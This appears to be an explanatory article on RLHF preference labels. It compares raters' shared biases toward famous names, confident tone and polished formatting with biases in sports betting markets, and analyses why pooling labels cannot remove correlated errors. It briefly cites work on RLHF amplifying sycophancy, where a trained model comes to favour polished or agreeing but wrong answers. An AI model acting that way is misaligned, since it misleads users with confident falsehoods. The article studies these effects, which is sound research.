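# Shared biases toward the famous, the confident and the polished in crowdsourced preference labels

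## How people's choices between answers become a training signal

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Developers of large language models gather these labels by the thousand and train chatbots on them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is used for tasks that have no answer key, since software cannot verify that a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. People can compare two attempts, and Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

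Raters can also share preferences that have little to do with quality. Many may choose an answer because it has a familiar name, a confident tone or a tidy layout, and the label doesn't record why they chose it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF as four steps. First, people compare a model's outputs. If several people judged the same output, the developer merges their judgments, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model to the results, which can score any answer, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

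### Where the labels come from

Laboratories publish little about how they buy labels from raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the best-documented cases, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Two contractors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, who judged about 40,000 pairs of answers. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most closely. They discarded the pair if even those three differed widely, and otherwise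 averaged them.

This is expensive work. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with the labels arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks.

Arenas are public sites where unpaid visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side, continues the conversation if they like, and picks the better one. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Visitors need no account, and they cast more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. The best-known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), works in much the same way. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward its rankings.

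Arena mainly uses votes to rank models, but the data can also end up in training. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site tests companies' unreleased models under code names and shares conversation data with those companies to help them improve the models.

A language model can also do the rating. Such a model is called an LLM judge, and using one costs less than hiring people. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, used Qwen 3 235B, a large open-weight model, to label answers, then trained both reward models and chatbots on the labels. But a judge modeled on human raters can inherit their biases, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) points out. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know what mix of human and machine labels went into the latest models.

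A label is a relative judgment, no matter who gives it. A rater may choose a wrong answer because the other one seemed worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### From choices to scores

A pile of choices does not yet give any answer a score. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score $s$ and assumes that

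$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

The log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's score. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance, a lead of 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave them unchanged.

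Arenas apply the same formula to whole models. Each model gets one score, each vote counts as a game between two models, and a regression finds the scores that best fit the votes. The regression can also include other variables, which is how Arena adjusts its rankings for style.

The formula makes a strong assumption about people: that their preferences can be captured by giving each answer a single number. This rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out to relax that restriction. The number also has to reflect many things at once. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

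### From scores to a reward model

A chatbot in training produces answers that no rater has ever seen, so the developer needs something that can score new text. A reward model does this job. It is usually a language model with one extra output layer, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number $r$. For each labeled pair, Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, gives the quantity to minimize, the loss, as

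$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. Statisticians will recognize the procedure: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

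Disagreement among the raters determines how large a gap the reward model learns between two answers' scores. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 55 choose A. Scoring the answers equally gives an average loss of 0.693. Putting A ahead by 0.2 lowers the loss to 0.688, but putting A ahead by 1 raises it to 0.763, because the 45 dissenting labels add more loss than the other 55 remove. The loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2, the log-odds of a 55–45 split. Given enough labels and a flexible enough model, the reward gap therefore matches the raters' log-odds, regardless of why they chose as they did.

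That holds when all 100 labels go into training. If the developer first merges them by majority, the pair enters training as a win for A, and the merge discards the 45 dissenting labels. According to Coyne, every developer has to choose whether to pass on just the majority's choice or the share of raters behind it.

### From reward to policy

The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, developers subtract a penalty for distance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

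$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The number $\beta$ stands for optimization pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes the policy toward answers with high reward. (Many texts, including Lambert's lectures, put $\beta$ in front of the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.)

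The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a variant of it.

Best-of-N applies the reward without changing the model. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N puts more pressure toward high reward, since the winner comes from further up the range of rewards. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses up to 32 answers per prompt to test how well reward models choose among them. The developer can send the winners straight to users or use them as new training data.

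Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains that DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, so fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the labels trains the policy directly.

### What goes into a rater's choice

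Nothing along this path separates a good reason for preferring an answer from a bad one. To keep track of the difference, think of the gap that a rater perceives between answers A and B as a sum:

$$\text{perceived gap} = \text{quality gap} + \text{shared bias} + \text{individual error}.$$

The quality gap is how much better A really is. Shared bias is error that pushes many raters in the same direction. Individual error, such as a misread line or a lapse of attention late in a shift, is independent of other raters' errors. A rater chooses A when the sum of these three is above zero. If individual errors center on zero and follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), the share of raters who choose A follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a score gap equal to the quality gap plus the shared bias. Individual errors affect how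 divided the raters are, but they are not part of the score gap.

What counts as quality depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes several. Raters may stand in for the designers, judging as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or, if they are a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave. A whole crowd can be wrong about a fact, because facts don't depend on votes, but calling the raters' shared taste an error is harder to justify when they have the authority to decide.

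Shared bias can start with what people notice. Salience is how readily a feature catches attention, whatever its relevance to quality. A bold heading is more salient than a wrong digit in the fourth line, even though the digit matters more. Popularity bias is favoring an option because it is famous or familiar, beyond what its quality warrants. Famous things are often good, so preferring them is not always a bias.

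Fame, confidence and surface appeal influence raters in different ways, and evidence about one does not settle the others. Raters may favor an answer because a famous model wrote it, so arenas hide model names to reduce what Termignon and colleagues call brand and expectation biases. Hiding the model's name does not remove any preference for answers that mention a famous brand, author or institution. An answer without hedges sounds as if its writer knew, and a rater who cannot check the content may take the confident tone as evidence. Length, headings, bold text, lists and citations can make an answer look thorough or just pleasant to read. Researchers can count hedging words as easily as bullet points, so tone and layout are both measurable surface features, but they affect raters differently. A confident tone changes what the rater believes about the facts, whereas a good layout can win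 over someone who has formed no view of them.

### A plain correct answer and a polished wrong one

Suppose a user asks what year two countries signed a treaty. One answer gives the right year in one plain sentence, while the other gives the wrong year under a bold heading, followed by a neat list of background facts.

Suppose the correct answer is better by 0.4 in log-odds. With no shared bias, about 60% of raters would choose it, a modest but plausible lead if many raters do not look up the year. Now suppose the wrong answer is more polished, and raters in general favor it by 0.6 for that reason. The wrong answer is then ahead by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and about 55% of raters choose it. These numbers are illustrative.

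The labels reflect only the net advantage of 0.2. A wrong answer with a polish bonus of 0.6 and a quality deficit of 0.4 wins 55% of comparisons, as does an answer that is better by 0.2 and has no bonus. A summary statistic computed from the labels can't separate the bonus from the difference in quality either. Shapira and colleagues, who study answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, measure rater bias as the average log-odds with which raters prefer those answers to ones that correct the mistake. For the treaty question, this measure would give 0.2, the bonus for polish minus the penalty for being wrong.

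A developer, however, pools thousands of labels, from many raters and on many prompts, and trains a model on them. Researchers disagree about what this does to the 0.6. Some expect pooling to cancel most of what raters get wrong, at least if their errors are not too strongly correlated. Others expect training to amplify whatever the raters have in common. Still others doubt that the bonus is an error at all, since people may simply want answers that are well presented.

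## What betting markets show about favorites and famous names

Researchers can use sports bets to separate quality from shared bias, which they cannot do with preference labels alone. Bettors, like raters, choose between two options, often on a quick impression, but a few hours later the result shows which choice was right. Economists and psychologists use those results to measure where bettors as a group make mistakes.

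### Odds, implied probability and the point spread

Suppose a bookmaker, a firm that sells bets at prices it sets itself, offers decimal odds of 1.25 on a strong team (the favorite) and 4.00 on its weak opponent (the underdog, or longshot in racing). A $1 bet on the favorite returns $1.25, including the stake, if the team wins and nothing if it loses. The break-even win rate is the reciprocal of the odds, which is 80% (1/1.25) for the favorite and 25% (1/4.00) for the underdog. These rates add up to 105%, and the extra 5 points are the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each rate by 1.05 removes the margin and gives the implied probabilities, about 76% and 24%.

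If the odds are accurate, teams with an implied probability of 76% win about 76% of their games. Bets on these teams are overpriced if they win less often and underpriced, at least compared with other bets, if they win more often.

The usual bet in American football involves a point spread. If the bookmaker makes the strong team a 10-point favorite, a bet on that team pays only if it wins by more than 10 points, which bettors call beating the spread. A bet on the underdog pays if the underdog wins the game or loses by fewer than 10 points. A bettor typically risks $110 to win $100, and so has to win 110 of every 210 bets, or 52.4%, to break even.

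An accurate point spread gives both sides an even chance of winning the bet. In the sum that describes a rater's choice (quality gap plus shared bias plus individual error), this sets the quality gap to zero. Individual errors should then split bettors about evenly. If bettors lean the same way in game after game, they probably share a bias.

### Football bettors pick too many favorites

In the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season, 285 people paid $250 each to enter an online bookmaker's contest. Every week they picked five games against the spread, and 60% of the prize money went to the person with the most correct picks. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, analyzed their 19,770 picks and found that 60.6% were on favorites. The share was 56.1% when the favorite played at home and 68.2% when it played away. The preference was widespread, with three-quarters of the contestants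 picking favorites more often than underdogs.

These picks also suggest that the bettors' errors were not independent. If every contestant had tossed a coin, the more popular side would have attracted between 50% and 55% of the picks in nearly two-thirds of the games, but it did so in only a fifth. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side, and the splits were more lopsided in games that attracted more picks. Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, similarly finds that the favorite's share of the bets rises as more people bet. Games that attract many bettors may differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that larger crowds divide more evenly.

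Picks of visiting favorites won only 47.8% of the time, while the much rarer picks of home underdogs won 57.7%. A single season is a small sample, so Levitt also checked almost 5,000 games over 21 seasons. Visiting favorites beat the spread in only 46.7% of their games. Someone who had bet against every one of them would have won 53.3% of the time, just enough for a profit.

Why didn't the bookmaker raise the spread until the money balanced? Levitt's answer is that balance is less profitable. Let $f$ be the share of the money on the favorite, $p$ the chance that the favorite beats the spread, and $v$ the commission on losing bets, normally 0.1. The bookmaker's expected profit per unit bet is

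$$(2+v)(f + p - 2fp) - 1.$$

With an accurate spread, $p = 0.5$ and the profit is $v/2$, or 5%, however the money is split between the two teams. If 63% of the money is on the favorite and the spread lowers the favorite's chance of covering it to 48%, the profit rises to 6.1%. Levitt estimates that bookmakers earned 23% more this way than they would have from balanced bets. They could not raise the spread much more, because informed bettors would then make money by backing underdogs.

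In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, the behavioral scientist Joseph Simmons writes instead that bookmakers mainly try to set accurate spreads. Both accounts contradict the popular idea that bookmakers seek equal money on each side, which Paul, Weinbach and Wilson (2014) also reject in *Bettor Habits When Point Spreads and Money lines are Offered*.

The picks Levitt studied came from a contest rather than separate cash bets. A big prize for first place rewards picking differently from other entrants, which should have weakened the lean toward favorites. Levitt also points out that the lean need not be irrational, since some people may enjoy cheering for the better team enough to accept slightly worse terms.

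### Choosing a side and estimating a margin

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, tested whether bettors pick favorites because they do not realize that the spread works against them. In an experiment that ran for a whole NFL season, fans wagered more than $20,000 on games with spreads that put favorites at a disadvantage. They picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage.

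The bias also grew over the season, although the fans could see how their earlier picks had turned out. Simmons and colleagues think the fans may have explained their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to keep trusting their gut. In Levitt's contest, by contrast, the share of picks on favorites fell from 63.4% in the first half of the season to 56.3% in the second, though Levitt could not tell whether that was peculiar to the year. Feedback may reduce the bias in some settings, but it did not remove it in either study.

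Asking fans to estimate the difference in points instead of choosing a side did remove the bias, and it made their predictions more accurate. An estimate can still be turned into a bet, because someone who expects the favorite to win by 7 points when the spread is 10 has in effect picked the underdog.

Simmons explains the contrast on Data Colada. When people are asked to bet against a spread, they first form an impression of who will win, which is an easier question. The favorite usually wins, so it comes to mind first, and people seldom talk themselves out of a first impression. Estimating the margin makes them think about the number that decides the bet. Consistent with this account, Paul and colleagues found that the favorite's share of bets was almost the same against the spread as in bets on which team would win, even though a favorite has to do more to beat a spread than to win.

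People might pick favorites because those teams are well known. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, ruled this out by hiding the teams' names. The 248 participants, who had all passed a short test on point spreads, saw the wins, losses, points scored and points allowed of teams in past professional basketball games. Each participant predicted the outright winner of 11 games and, separately, the winner against the spread. They chose the favorite against the spread 64.4% of the time, and a majority chose it in 34 of the 44 games. The faster people named the outright winner of a game, the more often they backed the favorite against the spread.

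In this sample, favorites happened to beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, so leaning toward them was not a serious mistake. But the crowd did not lean harder toward the favorites that went on to beat the spread. Visible strength was enough to produce the lean even without fame, since the names were hidden.

Asking people for estimates doesn't remove every bias, however. In *Goal-line oracles* (2025), volunteers estimated how many goals each team would score in all 380 matches of an English Premier League soccer season, with about 25 people taking part in a typical week. The study compared their average estimates with expected goals, which count each shot as its probability of going in. Over all teams the crowd was close, at 1.43 goals per match against 1.48, because its errors largely canceled out. It overestimated the six traditionally biggest clubs by 0.28 goals per match and underestimated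 nearly all the others. The crowd estimated 2.91 goals per match for Manchester City, which had 2.22 expected goals, and 1.37 for Brighton, which had 2.04.

The volunteers were few and mostly soccer fans, and the study can't show whether they overrated the big clubs for their fame or their past strength. The estimate for Manchester United, one of the most famous clubs, was almost exact. Asking for an estimate keeps people from answering an easier question, but it does not correct what they already believe about the teams.

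### When longshots attract too much money

In horse racing, the crowd often errs in the opposite direction. Longshots win less often than their odds imply and favorites win more often, a pattern known as the favorite–longshot bias. *Betting on a buzz* (Ramirez, Reade and Singleton, 2023) cites a review which found that longshots tend to be bad value in contests with many possible winners, such as horse racing and golf, while favorites tend to be bad value in contests with few. A tennis match has only two possible winners, yet most earlier studies of tennis found that longshots were bad value, though not by enough to make always backing the favorite profitable. In their own data from more than 10,000 women's matches, Ramirez and colleagues found no significant bias in either direction.

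A small error in probability can mean a large loss on a longshot. If a horse's odds imply a 2% chance of winning and its true chance is 1%, bettors who back it lose half their money on average, before the bookmaker's margin. The same one-point error on a horse with an implied chance of 50% costs them only 2%.

Economists have several explanations. Bettors may overestimate small probabilities, such as a 1% chance. Or they may know the chances and accept a lower average return because they enjoy the prospect of a big win. At racetracks, published forecasts may also mislead bettors who rely on them by overstating longshots' chances.

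The bias can even appear when bettors are right on average. Take a pool in which the bettors' own money sets the odds, so that a horse with 70% of the money has an implied probability of 70%. Suppose there are two horses and the favorite's true chance is 80%. Opinions about that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, so the average opinion is exactly right. Everyone stakes the same amount, and each person backs the favorite only if they think its chance is higher than the implied probability $\pi$. The share of people who think so is $(1-\pi)/0.4$, and in a pool that share must itself equal $\pi$:

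$$\frac{1-\pi}{0.4} = \pi, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{1.4} \approx 0.71.$$

The favorite's implied probability is 71% and the longshot's is 29%, but the true chances are 80% and 20%. The error comes from the way the pool turns different opinions into a price, since nobody in this example likes risk and there is no shared bias.

Evidence from betting exchanges, where people bet against one another instead of a bookmaker, is mixed. The economist Karl Whelan analyzed soccer bets on the exchange Betfair, separating the people who posted offers from those who accepted them. Before a match and early in it, both groups' behavior closely matched a model in which people who accept offers lose more on less likely outcomes. But *Home advantage and mispricing in indoor sports' ghost games* cites research on soccer exchange odds that found the reverse bias, large enough that a bettor could have profited from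 it.

Misjudged probabilities, a taste for risk and disagreement alone can all produce the same odds, but they have different implications for crowds in general. Of the three, only misjudged probabilities are a shared bias. A taste for risk is a preference, and disagreement is neither a shared bias nor a preference.

### Why popular teams sometimes get better odds

A famous team has many supporters, and some will bet on it at almost any odds, so a bookmaker could exploit them by offering worse odds. Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, discuss an earlier model by Kuypers that predicts this. In its main example, ten people have decided to bet on a match between Manchester United and Liverpool, and six of them are United fans who overrate their team. The bookmaker earns more by lowering the payout on United than by offering accurate odds.

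The model assumes that a United fan who finds the price too high will bet on Liverpool instead. Forrest and Simmons consider this unlikely, and compare it to a United fan buying a Liverpool shirt because United shirts have become too expensive. A fan is more likely to skip the bet or look for another bookmaker. If fans are a large part of the market and can easily compare prices, a bookmaker may do better by offering them good odds to win their business.

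To test this, Forrest and Simmons collected the odds on 1,510 matches in Spain's top soccer league between 2001 and 2005. They measured each club's popularity by its average home attendance in the previous season. They then estimated how a team's chance of winning depended on the probability implied by the odds, whether the team played at home, and how much larger its attendance was than its opponent's. If the odds already reflect everything relevant, the last two variables should not improve the prediction.

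An away team with an attendance lead of 10,000 in an otherwise average match was about 2 percentage points more likely to win than the other variables would predict. In 907 Scottish matches, the figure was about 5 points. Bets on the more popular club were therefore better value than they would otherwise have been. In the following Spanish season, bets on clubs with much larger attendances lost between 2% and 9%, depending on how big a lead Forrest and Simmons required, while random betting lost around 16%.

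*Sentimental Preferences and the Organizational Regime of Betting Markets* (Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch, 2011) found the same pattern in more than 16,000 English soccer matches, with bookmakers offering better odds on more popular clubs. The advantage was larger on weekends, when fans have more free time to bet. This makes it more likely that bookmakers are competing for fans, since the day of the week should not matter if they were simply underestimating the big clubs.

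American studies had found the opposite. Forrest and Simmons recount that bets on glamorous NFL teams lost more than other bets, and that illegal bookmakers in New York gave worse terms on local teams. They suggest that competition explains the difference. Nearly all Las Vegas bookmakers bought their odds from the same agency, and people who bet illegally tended to stay with a bookmaker they trusted. European bettors could compare many bookmakers' odds on a single website.

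Affection for a team can therefore improve its odds in one market and worsen them in another. Better odds on Barcelona may be a response to how many bettors want to back it, so they do not show that bettors underrate the team. To see which way the crowd leans, a researcher needs to know which teams people bet on as well as at what odds.

Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, had data on how much money was bet on each side of whether a soccer match would have more than 2.5 goals. In an average match, over 80% of the money was on a high score, which is more fun to cheer for than a low one. But neither side was systematically better value, so the odds alone would not have revealed the imbalance. Flepp and colleagues think bookmakers could not exploit it because prices were so easy to compare.

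Popular teams tend to be strong, because more supporters bring in more money for better players, so they are usually favorites too. Forrest and Simmons warn that studies can easily confuse the effect of being popular with the effect of being the favorite. If bookmakers offer worse odds on popular clubs, favorites will be bad value on average, and a researcher who ignores popularity may conclude that bettors dislike risk.

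In Forrest and Simmons's Spanish data, bets on popular clubs were good value and bets on strong favorites were bad value when the other variables were held fixed. In many matches these effects largely canceled because they applied to the same team, so a comparison of big clubs with small ones would have missed most of both. The regression leaves some doubt about the cause. Bookmakers may have given too little weight to club size, which matters because a rich club in poor form is more likely to recover. Forrest and Simmons consider this less likely, because other research had found bookmakers' forecasts to be at least as accurate as those of the best statistical models.

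### A burst of attention before a tennis match

Being famous is different from suddenly being in the news. Ramirez and colleagues measured sudden attention with the number of visits to tennis players' Wikipedia pages. For players $i$ and $j$, who are about to meet, their "buzz factor" is

$$\ln\frac{w_i}{\tilde w_i} - \ln\frac{w_j}{\tilde w_j},$$

where $w$ is the number of visits on the day before the match and $\tilde w$ is the median daily number over the past year. Dividing by the median removes lasting fame. A star whose page always gets 5,000 visits a day has no more buzz than an unknown who always gets 20.

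Danielle Collins was almost unknown when she reached the semifinal of the Miami Open in March 2018. The day before the match, her page had 39,955 visits, up from a median of about 26. The page of her opponent, Jelena Ostapenko, had 39, up from its usual 27. Collins had a buzz factor of almost 7 and lost the match.

Players with more buzz tended to lose, but less often than their odds implied, so the bookmakers had given the buzz too little weight. If attention had inflated these players' prices, they would have lost more often than their odds implied. Ramirez and colleagues interpret the buzz as useful information from a crowd, since people may look up a player because she has been playing unusually well. The effect was small. If a player's visits doubled relative to normal and her opponent's did not, her chance of winning was about 0.6 percentage points higher than the odds and rankings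 would predict.

Ramirez and colleagues simulated bets at the bookmaker Bet365 on matches from January 2019 to February 2020 and reported returns of 17% to 29%. In *Not feeling the buzz*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2025) repeated the analysis with the same data. They reproduced the mispricing and the returns, but found that much of the profit came from a single bet.

One simulated bet was on Polona Hercog to beat Misaki Doi at the 2019 Miami Open. The data listed Bet365's odds on Hercog as 5.50, almost certainly an error, since the best odds at any of several dozen bookmakers were 2.10. The simulation staked more when the odds looked more generous, so it put 39% of its betting budget on Hercog, who won. When Clegg and Cartlidge removed that match, the returns on the two main strategies fell from 17% and 29% to losses of 7% and 6%. A strategy that bet only on evenly matched players still returned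 12%, and random betting did as well or better in only 0.2% of simulations.

That strategy made no further profit after February 2020. In nearly 14,000 new observations up to August 2023, the buzz factor no longer predicted errors in the odds. Bookmakers may have learned to take attention into account, or the original effect may have been partly luck. Either way, the evidence that attention distorts tennis odds is weak, and the evidence that exists shows that attention contained information the odds did not reflect.

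### How bets differ from preference labels

Levitt could measure the bettors' bias because he knew both how often they picked favorites and how often favorites beat the spread. A developer with a set of preference labels usually knows only what the labelers picked. A reward model trained on the picks in Levitt's contest would learn to score favorites above underdogs by about 0.43, the log-odds of the 60.6% share of picks that went to favorites. The developer couldn't tell from the picks alone that favorites beat the spread slightly less than half the time.

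Point spreads also make shared bias look more decisive than it would be in most labels, because they remove the difference in quality between the two sides. Two answers to a prompt can differ greatly in quality. An answer that is better by 2 in log-odds wins 88% of comparisons, and it still wins about 83% if the other answer has an undeserved advantage of 0.43. The betting results are most relevant to answers of similar quality, where a small bias can change which one wins.

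Raters also have an advantage over bettors. A bettor has to predict something that has not happened yet, while a rater has the answers in front of them and can often check them. But raters may not check, since they face no penalty for picking the wrong answer. Bettors leaned toward favorites even though they lose money when they are wrong.

In a betting market, someone who knows better than the crowd can bet against it and profit. This keeps prices from drifting too far, but only when the error is larger than the bookmaker's margin. The spreads on visiting favorites were off for two decades, by barely enough to make betting against them worthwhile. Preference labels have no such check. An arena visitor who looks up a date and finds that the polished answer is wrong gets one vote, the same as a visitor who only glanced at the headings. If one paid rater disagrees with the rest, that rater's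 label may be discarded. Nvidia's dataset, for example, kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed most closely.

Every bet also ends in a result, but most preference labels are never checked against one, because developers use them largely for tasks without an answer key. Results would not necessarily make raters less biased, since the fans in the experiment by Simmons and colleagues became more biased over a season of results. But results would let someone else measure the bias, as Levitt did.

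Finally, bets let researchers measure a preference in money. When fans back a team they love at poor odds, researchers can calculate how much expected money they give up. Raters give up nothing by preferring a well-formatted answer, so their labels don't show how much accuracy they would trade for the formatting, or whether they noticed the trade-off.

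## The view that pooling many labels cancels the errors

A developer who worries about unreliable raters can hire more of them. Raters err in different directions, so their errors should cancel once enough labels are combined. An eighteenth-century theorem and a basic fact about averages support this hope.

### The case for pooling

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that a jury can be far more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern form. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

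Each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on the correct side with probability $p$. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches $p$ as the number of votes grows. Since $p$ is above one half, the majority ends up on the correct side.

Suppose for now that polish has no effect on the treaty question, so each rater has about a 60% chance of picking the right year. A majority of 11 raters would then pick it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

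Averages improve in a similar way. If $n$ raters each estimate how much better one answer is than another, and their errors are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With 100 raters, the typical error is a tenth of a single rater's.

Individual raters are noisy enough for pooling to matter. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people scored pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, some reading the answers and others listening to them. The study measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the raters. Reliability was 0.24 for a single reader, which is poor, and 0.74 for the average of about nine readers. The corresponding figures for listeners were 0.31 and 0.81.

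### What the pool estimates

Frick and colleagues relied on pooling when they built their test for reward models. They used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena and wrote that combining many diverse preferences gives "an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference". They said the size of the set reduces the noise in individual labels and keeps any one person's taste from dominating.

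An estimate is unbiased if it equals the target on average. If the target is the share of Arena's voters who prefer one answer to another, a random sample of their votes is an unbiased estimate of it, whatever their reasons for voting as they do. A taste for bold headings is part of what the population prefers, so it belongs in the estimate. (Arena's voters are people who choose to visit the site, so their preferences may differ from other people's.)

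Because correctness and human preference do not always align, Frick and colleagues built a second dataset from problems whose answers software can check. They also used nine reward models to train nine versions of a small Llama model, and let Arena's visitors vote on the results. A reward model's agreement with the earlier human votes predicted these new votes better than its accuracy at picking correct answers did. One would expect this if votes are a good guide to later votes.

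Pooling shrinks the individual errors in the sum that describes a rater's choice, but it leaves the quality gap plus the shared bias. A developer who wants to estimate quality from the pool also has to assume that the shared bias is zero, because adding raters does not remove it.

### Raters who never meet can still err together

Working alone does not make raters independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who never communicate can still be subject to the same influences. Two raters on different continents see the same pair of answers under the same instructions, and both may have learned to associate a tidy layout with careful work. Football fans likewise leaned toward favorites without having to consult one another.

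One can restore independence by holding the shared influences fixed. Among pairs in which the wrong answer is the polished one, the remaining disagreement among raters may well be individual error. But on those pairs the theorem's other premise, that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, fails. When the wrong answer to the treaty question is the polished one, each rater has only a 45% chance of being right, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

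A revised jury theorem in the same encyclopedia entry allows for this by letting the raters' chance of being right vary from case to case. It requires that this chance exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the probability that the raters' chance of being right is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

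Suppose the better answer gets 55% of the votes on four pairs out of five, but only 45% on the fifth because raters favor the more polished answer. A single rater is right 53% of the time, a majority of 101 about 71%, and a majority of 1,001 almost exactly 80%. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 80%. Pooling is well worth doing here, but even with 1,001 raters it leaves about a fifth of the pairs with the wrong label, nearly all of them pairs where raters favored the more polished answer.

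### The effective number of raters

Statisticians measure the cost of shared errors by asking how many independent raters would be as informative as a correlated group. Let $e_i$ be the error of rater $i$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors has $n$ variance terms, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

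$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The mean of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of raters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in most studies, the effective number of raters is 100/10.9, or about 9, so about nine-tenths of the labeling budget is wasted. Hiring 900 more raises the effective number only to 9.9, and it can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10.

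The formula covers only how errors scatter around their average. If that average is $b$ instead of zero, because raters favor polish on every pair, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is $b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$, and the first term does not depend on $n$.

### Averaging preserves a shared bias and majority voting amplifies it

When raters share a bias, its effect depends greatly on whether the developer passes on the percentage of raters who chose each answer or only the majority's choice. The table compares the two for the treaty example, assuming raters' individual errors are independent.

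| Raters per pair | Expected share for the wrong answer | Chance that the majority picks it | Reward gap learned from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 55% | 57% | 0.3 |
| 11 | 55% | 63% | 0.5 |
| 101 | 55% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 1,001 | 55% | over 99.9% | about 7 |

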